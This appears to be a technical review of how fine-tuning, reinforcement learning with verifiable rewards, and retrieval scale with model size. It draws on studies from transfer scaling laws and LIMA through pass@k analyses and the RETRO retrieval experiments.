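Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much task data pretraining is worth. They trained some models on Python code from scratch, and fine-tuned others on Python after pretraining them on ordinary text. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed

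$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and $N$ is the number of parameters, not counting those that encode vocabulary and position. For models pretrained on text, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 140 million characters, nearly 500 times the fine-tuning data. The measured figure was closer to 1,000 times. A model ten times larger gets $10^{0.38}$, or about 2.4, times as much from its pretraining, or about 340 million characters. Ten times more fine-tuning data would multiply $D_T$ by only $10^{0.18}$, or about 1.5. Making the model ten times larger therefore raises $D_T$ roughly as much as collecting 100 times more fine-tuning data.

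When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096, but $\beta$ stayed at 0.38. They suggest that $\alpha$ measures how close the pretraining data is to the task (a smaller $\alpha$ means closer data) and that $\beta$ depends on the task and the type of network.

The law supports the first claim, since a larger model can match a smaller one with much less fine-tuning data. It gives less support to the second, because multiplying the fine-tuning data by ten multiplies $D_T$ by 1.5 at every model size.

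Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula only on Python, and applying it to a model as large as GPT-3 meant extrapolating by two orders of magnitude. The formula fit only when models had at most a tenth of the data they would need to approach their best performance. With plenty of Python, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, as if pretraining had left them in a state that was hard to change.

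### Model size and data in one formula

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured the loss after fine-tuning directly. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to translate English into German or Chinese and to summarise news articles. They compared three methods. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA freezes the model and trains small matrices that it adds to the model's weights. Prompt tuning also freezes the model and trains only a set of numerical vectors placed before the input. In each case they fitted

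$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the model size, $D$ the number of fine-tuning examples, and $E$ the part of the loss that neither a larger model nor more data removes. The exponents have different meanings from those in the transfer law:

| Task | Method | Size exponent $\alpha$ | Data exponent $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Full fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.15 |
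| English to German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 |
| English to German | Prompt tuning | 0.40 | 0.051 |
| English to Chinese | Full fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| English to Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 |
| English to Chinese | Prompt tuning | 0.33 | 0.015 |
| Summaries | Full fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.087 |
| Summaries | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.030 |
| Summaries | Prompt tuning | 0.10 | 0.025 |

With full fine-tuning on German, doubling the model size removes 30% of the reducible loss (the part above $E$), and doubling the data removes 10%. A model twice as large can therefore reach the same loss with about 11 times less data, because $2^{0.52/0.15}$ is about 11. The factor is about 7 for summaries and 5 for Chinese. These results strongly support the first claim.

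The same formula contradicts the second claim. Extra data removes the same fraction of the reducible loss at every model size, so the loss falls by less in a larger model, which has less reducible loss to start with. If the reducible loss is 1.0 for one model and 0.7 for a model twice its size, tripling the data lowers the loss by about 0.15 for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger one.

That conclusion depends on multiplying the two factors. If they were added, as $A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta} + E$, extra data would lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. Zhang and colleagues tested both formulas on settings left out of the fit. The multiplicative formula had a lower average error on German (0.0048 against 0.0079) and Chinese (0.018 against 0.022), but a slightly higher one on summaries (0.014 against 0.013). The differences are small, and both fits use only four model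 sizes. The largest model also did worse on Chinese than the formula predicted, partly because its pretraining had been unstable.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested the question more directly. It used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples of a customer's task. Tripling the examples lowered the loss by about 20% on a leasing task and about 8% on a security task, with nearly the same percentages at all three model sizes.

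One reason may be that tasks differ in how much pretraining helps with them. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) writes the loss as

$$L = (G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining data and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. More pretraining shrinks the second term in the brackets but leaves $G$, the transfer gap, as it was. When $G$ is large, only task data can reduce the loss much further.

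These power laws may not hold for very small datasets. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-Tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin et al. (2024) found an earlier phase in which the loss does not yet follow a power law. They explain this phase by treating pretraining as equivalent to some amount of task data the model has already learned. If pretraining is equivalent to 10,000 examples, the first 100 new ones increase the total by only 1%.

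### The superficial alignment hypothesis

An experiment in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggested that a small dataset might be enough to fine-tune a model. This would follow from the paper's superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that alignment, the paper's term for the training that follows, teaches it which formats to use with people.

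"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with good responses, and used no preference tuning. Of these examples, 750 came from online forums and how-to guides, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Human raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with a preference-tuned OpenAI model. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues rated 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and judged half excellent and 12% failures.

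This shows that 1,000 examples can teach a large model to behave like an assistant, but not that smaller models need more. Preliminary experiments suggested that 1,000 examples could also tune a 7-billion-parameter model, though Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 for their main tests at that size. In those tests, filtering the examples for quality raised average helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind seemed to have little effect.

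### Style, reasoning and new facts

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following, or questions that require several facts. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. They scored the models on tasks with checkable answers because raters who compare two responses may reward style more than correctness.

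They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the LIMA examples and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K's school word problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging the responses with the prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

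Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the mistakes by type to see what improved with more data. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling by 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full dataset of several thousand, so the hypothesis describes style well but reasoning badly. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the effect of chat training lies in a narrow set of stylistic words and that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

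New facts differ from both because the pretrained model has no knowledge of them to bring out. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3's pretraining data ended. They report that a model already fine-tuned to answer in several steps learned and used the new facts better than the pretrained model did. But before either model saw the new facts, the fine-tuned model already answered 32% of the direct questions correctly, compared with 8% for the pretrained model.

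More fine-tuning data can damage a model's factual knowledge. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned five models on between 60 and 1,920 factual entries. Accuracy peaked at 240 entries and often fell considerably after that. With 1,920 entries, accuracy depended heavily on how well the model knew the facts before fine-tuning.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more from additional data. They compared Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to ones with 70 billion, and some of the larger models' accuracy curves bent upwards. O'Neill and colleagues found equal returns across sizes, but the two results may be compatible because O'Neill and colleagues measured loss rather than accuracy. If ten times more examples multiply accuracy by 1.3 at both sizes, a model that starts at 20% gains 6 points and one that starts at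 40% gains 12. A constant multiplier did not always explain the larger models' advantage, but Raghavendra and colleagues could do only a few training runs at 70 billion parameters.

### A thousand reasoning examples

In 2025, two projects called s1 and LIMO extended the idea from conversation to reasoning. Each fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on about a thousand carefully chosen problems with long worked solutions, and each reported strong results in competition mathematics. Alibaba had already post-trained the model, so the new examples didn't have to teach mathematics from the beginning.

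These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning improves with more data, because a thousand examples can produce a large gain and still leave room for further improvement. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning loss as falling quickly at first and then levelling off.

Examples of this kind may work less well for smaller models. In the distillation experiments of Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions than on long ones, even though each had plenty of examples (7,500 problems). This suggests that an s1-style dataset would be a poor choice for a very small model, but Li and colleagues did not test the s1 or LIMO examples.

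*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training on many reasoning examples a few times with training on fewer examples more often, keeping the total number of updates fixed. For both Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, fewer examples with more repetition gave better scores on two mathematics contests and a graduate-level science test. More training on the same data may therefore meet some of the apparent need for more data.

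### Measuring the information in an adaptation

Part of the dispute over the hypothesis comes from its wording, since "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with the length of a program. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when it can use the model's weights:

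$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ with } \theta \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the chosen score and $\theta$ the weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples, or trained parameters such as LoRA matrices, so the formula measures all three in bits. The hypothesis is then that access to a pretrained model shortens the program required for many tasks from very long to short.

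No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that worked. Prompts gave the best results at the smallest lengths, training on a few examples did best at medium lengths, and LoRA did best at the largest. For three pretrained models, they report these scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Score at or near its best | Program length |
|---|---|---|
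| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |
| Olmo3, 7 billion | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3, 32 billion | 78.4% | 0.15 megabytes |

The largest model reached 72.2% with a program of only 545 bytes, a higher score than either smaller model reached at any program length tested. This is consistent with the claim that larger models need less data. However, SmolLM3 comes from a different family, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The lengths in the table also depend on how much extra data the last few points required.

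Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the definition to respond to Raghavendra and colleagues. Because the definition includes a target score, a short program may be enough for a good result even if the best possible result takes far more information. After SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo3 were post-trained, however, programs longer than about a kilobyte brought little further improvement on mathematics or instruction following. This may be partly because the post-training had included the training data for both benchmarks.

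### Data budgets in 2026

Practitioners today don't necessarily vary the amount of fine-tuning data with model size. In their main experiments, O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses, gave 5,000 examples to every model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used larger sets, of 10,000 and 15,000 examples, only on some tasks. With LoRA, the best learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, was also about the same at every size.

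O'Neill and colleagues recommend adding new examples before repeating old ones. Training on 10,000 new examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. This appears to contradict the advantage of repetition on reasoning data, but the two studies again used different measures. When O'Neill and colleagues repeated the 5,000 examples up to eight times, the loss began to rise after about two passes, while an automatic judge's ratings on the task held steady or improved. Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar with LIMA, and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its responses. The equal returns at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were also measured by loss, so they may not carry over exactly to answer quality.

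However, in the experiments with 10,000 and 15,000 examples, training on the data four times instead of once lowered the models' ability to follow general instructions in ten of twelve cases.

Fine-tuning a smaller model on a modest dataset can also be an alternative to using a larger one. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to find where information overlaps, conflicts or is unique. Training on a tenth of the data greatly improved the model, and training on a quarter made it competitive with the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. The rest of the data added only modest gains.

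## Reinforcement learning for reasoning across model sizes

Fine-tuning on examples requires good solutions from people or a stronger model. When a program can check the answer, as with a math problem or code that comes with tests, a model can instead learn from its own attempts. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike preference tuning, it uses a fixed rule rather than a reward model to score answers.

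### How a model learns from its own attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, starting from a pretrained model, as it explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 problems.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. R1-Zero also earned a reward for using the required format.
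3. Within each group of 16, every solution gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

4. An update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of 16 solutions is right, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. If eight are right, each right one gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

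A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts ($1 - 0.99^{16}$). A model with a 10% chance per attempt has an 81% chance. In a batch of 32 such problems, the first model would learn from about five and the second from about 26. The first would need nearly 170 attempts per problem to match the second's 81% chance.

The training signal depends on a model's success rate, not on size itself. Larger models should therefore learn more from hard problems, which they solve by luck more often, but a small model can get plenty of signal from easier problems.

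### Reinforcement learning or a stronger teacher

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters according to *AraReasoner* (2025), but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of them for each token. Part of the rise came abruptly after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length.

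In January 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways to make smaller models reason. It applied reinforcement learning directly to one 32-billion-parameter model and distilled R1 into another, and the distilled model did clearly better. But the distilled model learned from the solutions of R1, which is about 20 times its size, while the other learned only from its own attempts, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails at 32 billion parameters.

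### Final score, sample efficiency and gain

The widest size comparison comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. The scores are percentages, and the last column is an estimate of the most that training could add to the pretrained model's score:

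| Parameters | Final score, from pretrained model | Final score, from instruction-tuned model | Estimated maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 7.0 | 7.8 | – |
| 1.5 billion | 11.6 | 13.8 | – |
| 3 billion | 18.2 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| 7 billion | 33.8 | 38.0 | 18.8 |
| 14 billion | 45.0 | 48.8 | 25.2 |
| 32 billion | 54.0 | 59.0 | 32.8 |
| 72 billion | 60.7 | 61.7 | 30.8 |

The final score rises with each increase in model size. The gain rises up to 32 billion parameters, then falls slightly. If each pretrained model achieved its full estimated gain, its log-odds would rise by about 0.6 at 3 billion parameters, 1.5 at 32 billion and 1.3 at 72 billion, so the percentage scale isn't responsible for the pattern. These estimates are rough because they come from a curve fitted to the first 30% of training.

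To measure how much each model learned per problem, Tan and colleagues fitted

$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $L$ is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, $D$ the amount of training data and $N$ the model size. In one fit to the pretrained models, $K$ was 0.135 and $N_0$ was 11.5 billion. With those values, ten times more data removes about 1% of the mistakes at 0.5 billion parameters, 11% at 7 billion, 20% at 32 billion and 24% at 72 billion. Larger models thus learn more from the same problems, but the advantage flattens beyond 32 billion. At a fixed compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model was even ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because it could take more training steps.

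The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, though they scored lower than Qwen models of similar size. The improvement was mostly limited to mathematics. Scores on programming and science barely changed, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

The small models' poor results may partly reflect the choice of problems. Models of all sizes trained on the same set, and a model that ends up solving 7% of similar problems must have spent much of its training on groups of attempts with no successes.

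Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, found much less connection between size and gain. They trained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had seen. Every model in the table below went through general pretraining, further pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuning on worked solutions, and finally reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests, before and after the last stage:

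| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | One attempt | Gain | Any of 16 attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1 to 18.0 | 5.9 | 35.1 to 45.4 | 10.3 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 to 15.7 | 4.4 | 34.2 to 43.0 | 8.8 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8 to 17.5 | 4.7 | 34.5 to 45.1 | 10.6 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0 to 27.8 | 5.8 | 47.6 to 58.4 | 10.8 |
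| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1 to 20.1 | 6.0 | 36.0 to 49.0 | 13.0 |

With 80 billion tokens of pretraining, the larger model was no better than the smaller one before or after reinforcement learning. With 160 billion tokens, the larger model was far ahead both before and after, but it gained only about one point more from reinforcement learning than the smaller model did. In log-odds, the larger model gained slightly less (0.31, compared with 0.37 for the smaller model).

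A model's prior knowledge of mathematics mattered more. Reinforcement learning lowered some scores without the extra mathematical text, and its benefit grew as Qi and colleagues added more. The benefit shrank when they first did more fine-tuning on worked solutions. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore overlap, at least when the fine-tuning is extensive.

A third comparison suggests the opposite trend from Tan and colleagues. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after various kinds of post-training. It counted the answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. Reasoning training that started from a pretrained model fixed many answers in mathematics and logic, but larger models tended to show fewer changes in either direction.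 A ceiling effect may explain part of the drop in fixed answers. The study also grouped reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on reasoning, so the trend may not hold for either alone.

The best-supported claim is therefore that larger models reach higher final scores, provided they have had enough pretraining. There is also good evidence, from two model families up to about 70 billion parameters, that larger models are more sample-efficient, though each increase in size helps less. As model size increases, the gain over the starting model grows in some studies and stays level or shrinks in others, so it has no general relation to size.

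There is little evidence for models above 100 billion parameters. R1-Zero's gain of 62 points shows that reinforcement learning can still help a great deal at that size, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Tan and colleagues also tested two finished reasoning models on their 500 problems. GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.0% and Qwen3-235B scored 60.2%, compared with 61.7% for the team's own best model. Without the two models' scores from before reinforcement learning, we can't tell how much it improved them.

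### When the best method changes with size

Size can also affect which training method works best. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built a common framework, OXRL, and used it to train Qwen2.5 models with different algorithms on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning imitates correct solutions. DPO and SimPO learn from a fixed collection of better and worse solutions. SGRPO is a version of the reinforcement learning described above. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

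| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – |

SimPO trailed supervised fine-tuning by almost 16 points at 1.5 billion parameters but led it by more than 9 at 7 billion. Reinforcement learning was slightly behind supervised fine-tuning at 0.5 billion parameters and ahead of it at 1.5 billion, which Li attributes to the larger model producing enough correct solutions to learn from. Li didn't run reinforcement learning on models above 1.5 billion parameters, so the reversal at 7 billion was shown only for methods that learn from fixed data.

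Formatting accounts for much of SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters. The scores in the table require the answer in an exact form. Under a more lenient rule, SimPO's score drops by 4.9 points to about 81%, and that of supervised fine-tuning rises by 3.9 points to about 80%, so SimPO still catches up but barely leads. Formatting had an even larger effect at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one.

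The differences between methods also depended on the task. When Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on the harder MATH problems, their scores were within about half a point of each other, compared with a spread of 19 points on GSM8K. The study is therefore a good reason to test a method at the size one intends to use, but it is weak evidence that larger models reason better with SimPO.

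### New ability or greater reliability

A higher score on one attempt can mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the same ones more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%. With 100 attempts, however, the pretrained model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one will solve only the first.

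Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once before training and 19 after it, and it had already solved all 19 before training.

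Over 450 steps of reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on 821 competition problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256 attempts per problem. The pretrained model also assigned fairly high probability to a sample of the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them.

With so many attempts, a model could guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The team also saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

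The results of Qi and colleagues are less one-sided. In their table, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts by 9 to 13 points, so it didn't just help with single attempts. But 16 attempts may be too few for the untrained model to catch up. And when they continued the training beyond four passes over the data, the share solved within 16 attempts fell while single-attempt accuracy kept rising for a while.

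The reply with the most direct experiment is from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They start from the missing signal. Problems that a model never solves are the ones that would extend its ability, and they are also the ones that teach it nothing. Their method therefore gives the model a little outside help, in three rounds:

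1. They sample 256 solutions per problem to find out which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never.
2. They fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it rarely solves and ten just out of its reach.
3. They run ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current level.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The average covers two years of the AIME and a set of 500 easier problems. Yue and colleagues' pretrained model already solved 96% of the easier set within 256 attempts, so much of the gain probably comes from the AIME, which has only 30 problems a year.

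Cai and colleagues confirm the finding about ordinary reinforcement learning but also show that the limit is not fixed. Their method includes a teacher, so their results don't show that a model can pass the limit alone. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its pretrained version at every number of attempts.

Other replies claim that reinforcement learning can extend ability without a teacher. Cai and colleagues cite work in which models learned to solve problems they couldn't solve before, after longer and carefully controlled training, and studies that found more benefit when the evaluation also covered the reasoning. Longer training alone can't be enough, given Yue and colleagues' results over 450 steps, but they left open whether training on a much larger scale would change the result. R1-Zero doesn't settle that question for models above 100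 billion parameters, because its gain was measured on single attempts.

If ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, its gains should overlap with those from sampling many answers and picking a correct one.

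## Retrieval in models that remember more

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's parameters. Retrieval leaves them alone and gives the model something to read. Developers usually set it up like this:

1. They collect a store of text, such as Wikipedia or a company's documents, and cut it into short passages.
2. A small network called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
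3. The same network converts each incoming question, and a search program finds the passages with the closest numbers. A slower model, called a reranker, may then reorder the best candidates.
4. The program places the top few passages in the prompt along with the question.

The gain from retrieval could shrink as models grow, because larger models memorise more of their pretraining text and so need to look up fewer facts. The opposing argument is that a larger model may use retrieved text better, because it may be better at finding the answer in a passage, reasoning with it, and ignoring irrelevant passages.

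Both arguments fit the formula for self-correction, $(1-a)\,r - a\,s$, if $a$ is accuracy without retrieval, and $r$ and $s$ are the rates at which retrieval repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones. Memorising more raises $a$, which leaves fewer answers to repair and more to spoil. Reading the retrieved text better raises $r$ and lowers $s$.

### Popular and rare facts

Suppose half the questions on a test are about popular subjects and half about rare ones. Larger models remember many more of the popular facts but only a few more of the rare ones. For 60% of questions, the search finds a passage with the answer, and the model then answers correctly. For the other 40% it finds an irrelevant passage, which spoils half of the answers that the model would have got right. A model that scores $a$ alone therefore scores $0.6 + 0.2a$ with retrieval:

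| Model | Popular questions | Change | Rare questions | Change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% to 66% | +36 | 10% to 62% | +52 | +44 |
| Medium | 60% to 72% | +12 | 15% to 63% | +48 | +30 |
| Large | 90% to 78% | −12 | 20% to 64% | +44 | +16 |

The average gain from retrieval is 28 points smaller for the large model than for the small one, and popular questions account for 24 of those points. On questions about rare facts, retrieval still adds 44 points to the large model's score. How the gain changes with model size on a real benchmark therefore depends heavily on its mix of popular and rare questions.

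Differences in how well models read the passages can also change the trend. If the small model finds the answer in only half of the passages that contain it, its average gain drops to 14 points. The gain then rises from 14 to 30 points and falls to 16 as model size increases. If irrelevant passages cause the large model to lose only a tenth of its right answers instead of half, its loss on popular questions becomes a gain of 2 points.

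Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar split in real models. They wrote roughly 14,000 questions on facts such as who directed a film, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They tested ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. The differences were larger over all questions, where the 20-billion-parameter model scored 25% and GPT-3 scored 35%.

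Giving GPT-3 one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question raised its score by 7 points. Retrieval corrected wrong answers on 17% of the questions and made right answers wrong on 10%. Most of the new errors came from failed searches. The paragraph contained the right answer for only 14% of those questions, compared with 88% of the corrected ones. Overall, retrieval corrected about 26% of the answers GPT-3 had gotten wrong without it and made wrong about 29% of those it had gotten right. At those rates, retrieval would lower the score of any model that already answered more than 47% of the questions correctly.

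Smaller models gained more from retrieval. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it, so the smaller model probably gained more than 10 points. Retrieval sometimes lowered large models' scores on questions about popular subjects.

Mallen and colleagues therefore tried retrieving text only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, whereas newer agents decide for themselves when to retrieve. They set the thresholds to maximize accuracy on a separate set of questions. With these thresholds, small models used retrieval for almost every question, while GPT-3, paired with keyword search, used it for only 40%. This is direct evidence for the substitution argument, at least for public facts about well-known subjects.

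Asking the model to write its own background paragraph instead of retrieving one showed the opposite pattern. It helped GPT-3 considerably but did little for the smaller models, presumably because they had memorized less.

### Copying an answer and reasoning with a passage

How well a model must read depends on the question. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers and other sources, and placed three passages in each prompt. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved most on tests of factual recall:

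| Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1% | 77.0% | 12.9 |
| Natural Questions (search-engine queries) | 26.6% | 34.6% | 8.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 45.8% | 49.3% | 3.5 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6% | 39.4% | 2.8 |

This model beat the plain 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the two factual tests with less than a tenth of the store, but it didn't match the larger model on the two exams even with the whole store.

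Shao and colleagues also compared two other model families, Pythia and OLMo. Pythia models were trained on up to 300 billion tokens, and OLMo models on up to 2 or 3 trillion tokens of better data. With retrieval, the two families did about equally well on the factual tests for the same training compute. But on the exams, Pythia models stayed near chance even at 12 billion parameters, while OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters benefited consistently from retrieval.

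Models thus seem to learn to copy a fact from a passage early in training and to reason with a passage later. A parameter threshold would be misleading here, as it was for step-by-step prompting, because the largest Pythia model was bigger than either OLMo model. The Pythia models may still have gained a little, since scores near chance can hide small improvements.

### Constant and shrinking gains

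*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), one of the first large studies of scale, reported that retrieval's gain doesn't shrink as models grow. It introduced RETRO, a model that reads text in chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, RETRO retrieves similar chunks, and the text that followed them, from a store of up to 1.75 trillion tokens. The retrieved text enters the model through extra layers in the network rather than through the prompt.

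Most RETRO models used retrieval throughout pretraining, so they weren't examples of post-training enhancement. But Borgeaud and colleagues also added retrieval layers to already pretrained models and trained only those layers, on 3% as much text as in pretraining. These models performed almost as well as those trained with retrieval from the start.

They measured how well the models predicted web pages in bits per byte, where lower is better:

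| Parameters | Plain model | With retrieval | Reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 million | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 425 million | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 16% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 15% |
| 7.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 15% |

The parameter counts include the extra layers, which the plain models lack. Borgeaud and colleagues describe the gain as constant and compare it to making the model about ten times larger. The relative reduction is constant, but the absolute reduction falls by a quarter.

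Some of the gain came from copying, because the store contained near-duplicates of some test pages. But retrieval still helped on chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with the closest text in the training data. Retrieval helped least on news summaries, which had no copies in the store. The experiment also supports the reading argument, because the smallest model improved with up to 10 retrieved chunks and the largest with up to 40.

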